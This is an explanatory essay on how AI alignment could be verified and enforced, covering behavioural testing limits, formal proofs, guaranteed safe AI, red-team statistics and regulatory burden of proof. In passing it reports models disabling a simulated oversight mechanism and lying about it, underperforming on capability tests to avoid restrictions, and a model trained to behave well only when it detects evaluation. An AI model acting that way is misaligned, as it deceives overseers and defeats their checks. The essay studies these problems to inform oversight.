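# Verifying AI Alignment: What Evidence Could Show It, and Whether Regulators Can Enforce It

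## What would it mean to verify that an AI system is aligned?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have set for it. For example, an assistant that books the flight its user asked for, but uses a password it had no permission to use, is not aligned in that respect. Verification means that someone other than the developer (the company that trained the system) checks whether a claim about the system is true. Governments have begun to ask for such checks on the most capable systems. This raises the scientific question of what evidence could show that a system is aligned, and the institutional question of whether public authorities have the legal powers, staff, money and access to examine that evidence when the companies they supervise are far richer.

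The phrase "as intended" doesn't specify whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that the intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions can conflict. For example, a model that follows every instruction of a user planning a fraud is aligned with that user but with very few other people. So before anyone can verify alignment, someone has to write down whose intentions count and what they require.

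A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising medical papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes only models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. An evaluation is a designed test of what a model can do or tends to do. Assurance is justified confidence, short of proof, that a system meets a standard.

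Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters. They judged in January 2026 that the best existing practice reached the first level and that the two highest were not yet feasible.

### How a frontier model comes to behave as it does

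Reviewers can look for the line of code behind an ordinary program's behaviour, but a frontier model has no such line because it learns its behaviour in training. The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human ratings.

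The developer therefore chooses the data and the rewards, and the resulting weights produce the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The developer's own tests are thus part of building the model, which is one reason to want a separate check afterwards.

Training can fail because the reward is a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. Training can also fail when the reward is fine but the model learns the wrong thing from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot instead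 of collecting it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who call a model "safe" may be making any of four claims. Only two of them are about alignment.

| Claim | Example | Is it about alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | It can find unknown security flaws in widely used software | No, it concerns ability |
| The model tends to do X | It switches off monitoring software that gets in the way of a task | Yes |
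| The model has no hidden objective | It pursues no aim that it conceals from its developer and users | Yes |
| The developer followed its procedures | The company ran every test in its safety policy before release | No, it concerns the company |

One clear demonstration settles the first kind of claim, that a model can do something. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. This ability alone does not make a model misaligned, since the same skill helps engineers repair vulnerabilities, but it increases the harm a misaligned model could do.

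A claim about a model's tendencies is a claim about how often it does something and under what conditions. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about having done so when the researchers confronted them. This is good evidence of a tendency under that instruction in that artificial setting, but the experiments don't show how often the same models would do this when a customer makes an ordinary request.

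An auditor checks the fourth claim by reading records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to the public. But a company can faithfully follow a poor procedure, so a clean procedural audit supports a claim about alignment only to the extent that the procedures would have caught a misaligned model, which leads back to the third row of the table.

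### Why absence is the hard thing to show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort safety claims by the kind of evidence that can support them. They argue that observing a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has an ability, or to put bounds on its bias or robustness, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides a trait throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had the trait.

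The coin experiment is a simple example of the problem, with no concealment involved. As long as the coin stays put, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that walks to a fixed spot produce identical results, however many games anyone watches. Moving the coin revealed the difference, but an inspector looking for a hidden objective may not know what to change. Worse, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

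*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a necessary condition for an evaluation to verify alignment. Let θ be a hypothesis about what governs a model's behaviour in all situations, and let P_θ be the probability distribution over the records the evaluation would produce if θ were true. The evaluation can verify θ only if no other hypothesis θ′ gives the same distribution (P_θ′ = P_θ). Suppose the model's behaviour can depend on a cue that accompanies testing, such as the format of the questions. Then a model that always complies and a model that complies only when the cue is present would produce the same distribution of records, so passing the evaluation shows only that the model belongs to a set containing both.

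By Bayes' rule, the odds of θ against θ′ after seeing a test record D equal the earlier odds multiplied by P_θ(D)/P_θ′(D). If the two distributions are the same, that ratio is 1, so even a thousand more passes would not change the odds. Tests still rule out every model that misbehaves openly, but they cannot distinguish between the candidates that remain.

The result holds only if the model can detect a cue and is flexible enough to act on it. Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model can exist by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to diverge when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. The experiment does not estimate how likely a commercial frontier model is to be of this kind.

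A claim that a model lacks an ability is also an absence claim. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but showing that it cannot requires an argument that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give such help. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

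Specialists disagree about how much all this matters in practice. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews. The experts differed over whether test scenarios that give a model an opening to misbehave provide meaningful evidence at all. They also differed over whether monitoring a model's actions in use and blocking dangerous ones could prevent harm well enough without strong advance evidence that the model is aligned. If it could, a regulator might accept the more modest claim that safeguards would stop the harm whatever the model's objectives were. UK AISI judges that present methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as the systems' limited ability to game evaluations.

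### What an enforced standard consists of

Any enforced safety standard has a measurable requirement, evidence that bears on it, an inspector with enough access to check the evidence, and a sanction for those who fail. The requirement has to be measurable so that people can tell who has failed, and without a sanction the standard is only advice. A speed limit has all four parts: a number on a sign, a radar reading, a police officer who may stop the car, and a fine.

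For frontier models, the requirement itself is unsettled. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define it for themselves. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. The evidence must also suit the requirement, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that current laws often presume more than the available evidence can show.

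An inspector's access can range from the model's outputs alone, through the developer's documents, to the weights and training data. The main bodies that do the checking are these:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing body in the Commerce Department.
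- METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming, the covert pursuit of an aim.
- FAR.AI looks for ways to break the safeguards that developers put around their models.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI have instead worked largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Seth and Sankarapu find that the evidence from those agreements is overwhelmingly about outputs.

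A recent American arrangement provides for outside auditors but no penalties. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

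### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether a model can be released when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before stopping its release, the developer can release it despite the doubt, whereas a rule requiring the developer to show that the model is safe enough would prevent the release. Evidence is usually inconclusive for claims that something is absent, so the choice of who carries the burden may affect what reaches the public more than any improvement in testing.

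*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a rule, also called affirmative safety, under which regulators could ask developers for positive evidence that they understand their systems and have adequate safeguards. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. *Taking control* (2023) describes a stricter version, which would ban development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer supplies such evidence, and would have government inspectors verify the results. It also criticizes company policies built around tests for dangerous abilities, because they let development continue until a test finds a danger, which in effect leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to stop it.

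One argument for putting the burden on developers is that they hold the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from international law. When New Zealand tried to continue the *Nuclear Tests* case, Judge Weeramantry wrote in a dissent that the party creating a threat of irreversible damage may have most of the facts about it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers can work out adequate safety practices more efficiently than a regulator can, because they have most of the expertise and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

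But *Taking control* also concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If that is right, a strict burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban until the science improves, while a lenient one would let companies present whatever evidence they have as sufficient. Nuclear regulation commonly sets a concrete level of risk that an operator may not exceed. Without a comparable figure for AI, a rule that developers must prove safety could require anything from a signed statement to near certainty.

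As GovAI describes it, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Developers do not have to convince the state of those claims before releasing a model.

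## Can alignment be proved mathematically?

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any number of passed tests because it covers every input, not only those that testers tried. A model also couldn't pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test, because the proof would be based on the program itself rather than on its observed behaviour. If developers could supply such proofs, regulators could put the burden of proof on them without in effect banning their products.

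Some theorists argue that computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, makes it impossible to prove alignment mathematically. The theorems they rely on are correct but too weak to support that conclusion. For today's models, the bigger obstacles are the size of the networks and the lack of a precise statement of what they should do.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has a given behavior, such as ever deleting a file, if some programs have that behavior and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can settle by counting.

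Safety is a property of what a program does, so the theorem applies to it. The proof shows that a universal safety checker could also solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works through the argument with an agent that must never open a safe:

1. Suppose there is a checker S that reads any agent's code and always answers correctly whether the agent will ever open the safe.
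2. Take any program P. Build an agent A that first runs P internally, so that nothing P does reaches the outside world, and then opens the safe.
3. If P stops, A goes on to open the safe. If P runs forever, A never reaches its second step, so the safe stays shut.
4. S therefore answers "safe" for A exactly when P runs forever. Anyone who wants to know whether P stops can build A and run S on it.

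But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose H(p, x) always predicted correctly whether program p stops when given input x. We could then write a program G that takes any program's code p and computes H(p, p). If the prediction is "stops", G loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", G stops. When G receives its own code as input, it does the opposite of what H predicts. So neither H nor S can exist.

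An inspector can still run agent A and wait, and if the safe opens, that is conclusive evidence of a violation. But a thousand uneventful steps don't prove that the safe will stay closed, because it may open on the next one. So the asymmetry between showing that something is present and showing that it is absent holds even for an inspector who can read all the code.

### One checker for every program, or one proof about one program

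Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. If an agent's code contains no instruction that could open a safe, anyone can read the code and prove that the agent will never open one.

Other programs are harder to verify. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an exception. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test of practical length. No one could certify it in November 2026, because the conjecture was still open, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it immediately. How hard a system is to verify depends on the system, and Rice's theorem gives no information about the difficulty of any particular case.

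A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in the core of an operating system, does this, and so rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle states the general condition. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of programs the checker must admit. The checker needs a set A, whose membership it can check, such that O ⊆ A ⊆ P. A regulator similarly needs a way to approve some good models without ever approving a bad one, but doesn't need a verdict on every possible model.

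### What the recent theorems assume

Pérez-Acle's main theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, that the rules concern visible behaviour, and that every approval rests on finite evidence that a machine can check. Then no rulebook, however long, can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for the rulebook's certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, commits the forbidden act of opening the safe. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. So the certificate doesn't exist, the search never ends, and the program is safe but unapproved. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

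Real computers have limits, and with a time limit of T steps, the question can be answered by running the program for T steps and watching what it does. But a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about that program, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take roughly T steps. For a machine with m bits of memory, the equivalent limit is about 2^m steps, which is too many to run even when m is only a few hundred.

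Such programs rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random small programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Verification is difficult because of programs written to defeat the checker. Random programs are a poor guide to trained networks, but the result suggests that the theorem matters most for a system that works against its inspectors.

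Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build alignment in from the start. If a developer begins with components that have a proven property and combines them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system has that property. One such property is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network has it, because producing one output takes a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If a system always stops and takes inputs of L bits, an inspector could in principle try all 2^L inputs. But a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possibilities, so Melo and colleagues suggest filtering outputs instead. A judge function J(i, o) decides whether output o is acceptable for input i, and the system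 replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default.

This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written human values as a function that a computer can evaluate, and they acknowledge that a system that always stops may still be misaligned. They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop, as in an AI agent that repeatedly plans, acts and looks at the result. The loop may never end, and a judge that approved each output has not evaluated their combined effect. A cap on the number of steps guarantees that the loop stops, but the judge still has to evaluate the whole sequence.

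Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that it is not enough for systems to always stop. Gumbau Mezquita defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction. The paper concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search can be impractically long in the worst case. It argues that this does not extend to a guarantee for every finite system that might come next, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and tractable (finishing in reasonable time) all at once.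 The eBPF verifier gives up completeness, and a regulator could do the same.

The second half of the argument concerns systems that change themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns a program x into its successor Φ(x). If Φ makes some safe programs unsafe, then Rice's theorem again implies, under some further technical conditions, that no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status. Using a second AI as a supervisor would not help, because the supervisor also changes and someone would have to certify it too.

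Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a certificate of lasting safety. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. It rules out a single algorithm that works for all starting programs, but a particular system might still come with a proof that it changes itself only in safe ways. The paper itself notes that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. A released model with fixed weights does not rewrite itself, and when its developer updates it, an inspector can examine the new version as a new system. An agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to what the theorem describes.

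### How large a network can anyone verify?

For a single pass through a neural network, then, the obstacle to a proof is size, not computability. Verification tools work with ranges of inputs instead of trying inputs one at a time. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range contains no bad output, no input in the starting range can produce one. But simple ranges ignore how quantities vary together, so they tend to widen with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. Using more elaborate shapes in place of ranges keeps the bounds tighter but requires more computation.

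These tools can prove only narrow properties. One is local robustness, which means that for a given input x and a small distance ε, the network f gives the same answer for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For an image classifier, this means slightly changing the pixels of one particular photograph cannot change its label. Another is a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, a secondary overview, gives about one million neurons as the largest network for which such properties can be verified, and only in specialised cases. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

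Frontier models are far larger. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, calls a model with a few billion weights "very small" and says it is still far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that computers store weights as rounded numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not hold for the program that actually runs.

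Even a tool that could handle a frontier model would provide little evidence of alignment if it proved only local robustness. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous instructions however the user misspells the request is locally robust.

Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting code from a neural network and proving properties of that code instead of the network itself. In one example, an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote out its method as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Because the proof covers only the extracted code, a developer would have to run that code in place of the network or show that the two always agree. No one has extracted a frontier model's behaviour as code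 in this way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach leaves the network unverified and checks what it proposes to do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
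- The verifier produces a guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules and a limit on the probability of a collision. The world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of people nearby. While the car drives, monitors check whether conditions still match the model's assumptions and switch control to a simpler backup system if they don't.

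Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the programme, explains the choice in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He agrees that proving things directly about transformers, the type of network behind language models, is unlikely to be practical, so he proposes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI may compute in any way, but it must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails.

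Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers, world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. Verifiers range from improvised testing at level 1 to a proof short enough for people to read at level 10, and strong guarantees require at least level 8. World models range from a simulator that no one can inspect to a model verified against the laws of physics. No one knows how to write the most ambitious specification, which would encode everything people might want in every context.

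The guarantee is always relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a flawless proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

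Some critics object that no engineered system is guaranteed never to fail. Martinez Suñe replies that the programme does not promise zero failures, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. That probability would give AI regulators a concrete risk limit like those nuclear regulators already have. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose the limit by collective deliberation.

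### Can anyone write the specification and the world model?

The rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify mathematically, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as whether the advice contains certain kinds of content, can fail once a capable system optimises against it, as training rewards do. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

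Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but it affects their approach more, since a proof is worth little if the statement is wrong. Their better reply is to start with tasks that are easy to specify. For instance, engineers can often define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

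DNA synthesis machines show how much depends on the choice of specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that such machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that the proposal was for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, and for the proof to show only that the machine cannot make any others. This is much more feasible, but it leaves the board with the hard task of judging which sequences are safe, and its list could contain a mistake that no proof would reveal.

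The dispute over world models is similar. Ammann argues that a world model need not be exact if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more. For example, if a model correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

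Such a model may allow so much that nothing useful follows from it. If a model of a conversation permits every possible human reaction, no one can use it to prove that a chatbot won't manipulate the user. If it permits fewer, someone has to show that real people never react in the ways it leaves out. Another commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds, who also commented on the article, called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and said he would like to see a demonstration project.

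Letting an AI learn the world model from data does not remove the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in any part of the system can affect its decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned models whose error researchers can measure, but treats world models that can be formally analyzed as a goal for the next generation of agents. The critics' case is therefore strongest for general-purpose assistants, which deal with people on any subject, and much weaker for a machine with a short list of permitted actions.

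### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the amount of expert labour required was a serious objection to all of this. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work, and they hoped AI could do much of it. In 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a shortage of experts is no longer a good reason to think such guarantees are out of reach.

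Cheap proofs could help regulators in particular, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The developer would pay for the search, and even a regulator with a small budget could run the checker without trusting the developer or the AI that found the proof. The result could serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

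The remaining work is to decide what to prove. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the exact statement of a famous conjecture long before an AI proves it, but alignment has no such statement. Suppose a company proves that its assistant never sends a customer's files to an outside address. If the formal statement counts only attachments, the proof can be correct even though the assistant pastes a file's contents into the body of an email. The proof checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement with the customer's interests in mind would notice the gap.

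Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ, but a person still has to say which candidate is right. They also describe a way to train AI to translate informal mathematics into formal statements. A translation counts as correct if the system can prove it and if it helps to prove other results, as the original did. This test works because mathematics has a large body of connected theorems. There is no comparable body of theorems about harm or honesty to test a translation against.

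Pérez-Acle advises regulators to make compliance depend on something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can then prove whether the program complied. Such a rule is enforceable, but compliance would not show that a system is aligned, since the system could publish an accurate statement before every action and still take harmful ones.

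## How much can testing establish?

Nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model mathematically, so developers and outside evaluators mostly test it. If the tests find no misbehavior, they put a probable upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, and more trials lower that limit. They cannot show that the model never misbehaves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence, testers rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

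(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They need about 3,000 clean trials to lower that limit to 0.1%, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

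The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. People already send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean an expected 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent. Reducing the expected number to one a day would require a failure rate of one in a billion, and showing that a model meets that rate would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

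Public test suites are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520, so a perfect score on it shows only that the model complies with fewer than about one in 174 such requests.

A clean run can be strong evidence about common failures, so Kaur doesn't conclude that these tests are worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves either 1% or 0.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the lower rate by almost 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

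A regulator can use this calculation to decide how many trials to require. If it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, it needs evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe rate is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

### What engineers learned from aircraft and reactors

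Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

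Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. The wait is much shorter if the software receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than real time. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy is 1.32 years.

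Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics. If observers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of one in the next 1,000. Observers who start with a favourable opinion can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the opinion, not the test.

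A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If n earlier products all met the standard, and observers again start with no opinion, the expected probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a frontier model with new abilities.

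Under British nuclear guidelines, plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its test results. They had to get any further safety from separate mechanisms. AI regulators could similarly cap the reliability that developers may claim from tests, and require monitors or other safeguards to make up the difference. But multiplying two safeguards' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. A monitor built from a language model similar to the one it checks could also fail on the same inputs as that model.

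### What the rule assumes

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

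The trials must also represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Otherwise, passing every trial puts no limit on how often the model could fail in use, because the failures could all occur on inputs the testers never tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test suite with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The suites may still resemble real attacks, which their designers were imitating, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

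Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, answers the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully about once in a million times. When they tried 25 rewordings that kept the meaning, the estimate for the worst one was 19%.

Testers also have to ask each question enough times, because a language model's output is partly random and its answers to the same question can differ. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when asked each one 10,000 times.

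Skilled attackers can replace some of this repeated testing. Kaur imagines a team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to raise the odds that much. But if the team's methods work equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety. To measure how good the methods are, testers need to try them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. Even a good success rate can mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and the known dangerous model did not.

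Finally, a test result continues to apply only if the model and its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failures. AI developers retrain models and change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the instructions may explain part of this.

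### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more representative by basing them on real use. They took conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

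The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right for 7 of the 13. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

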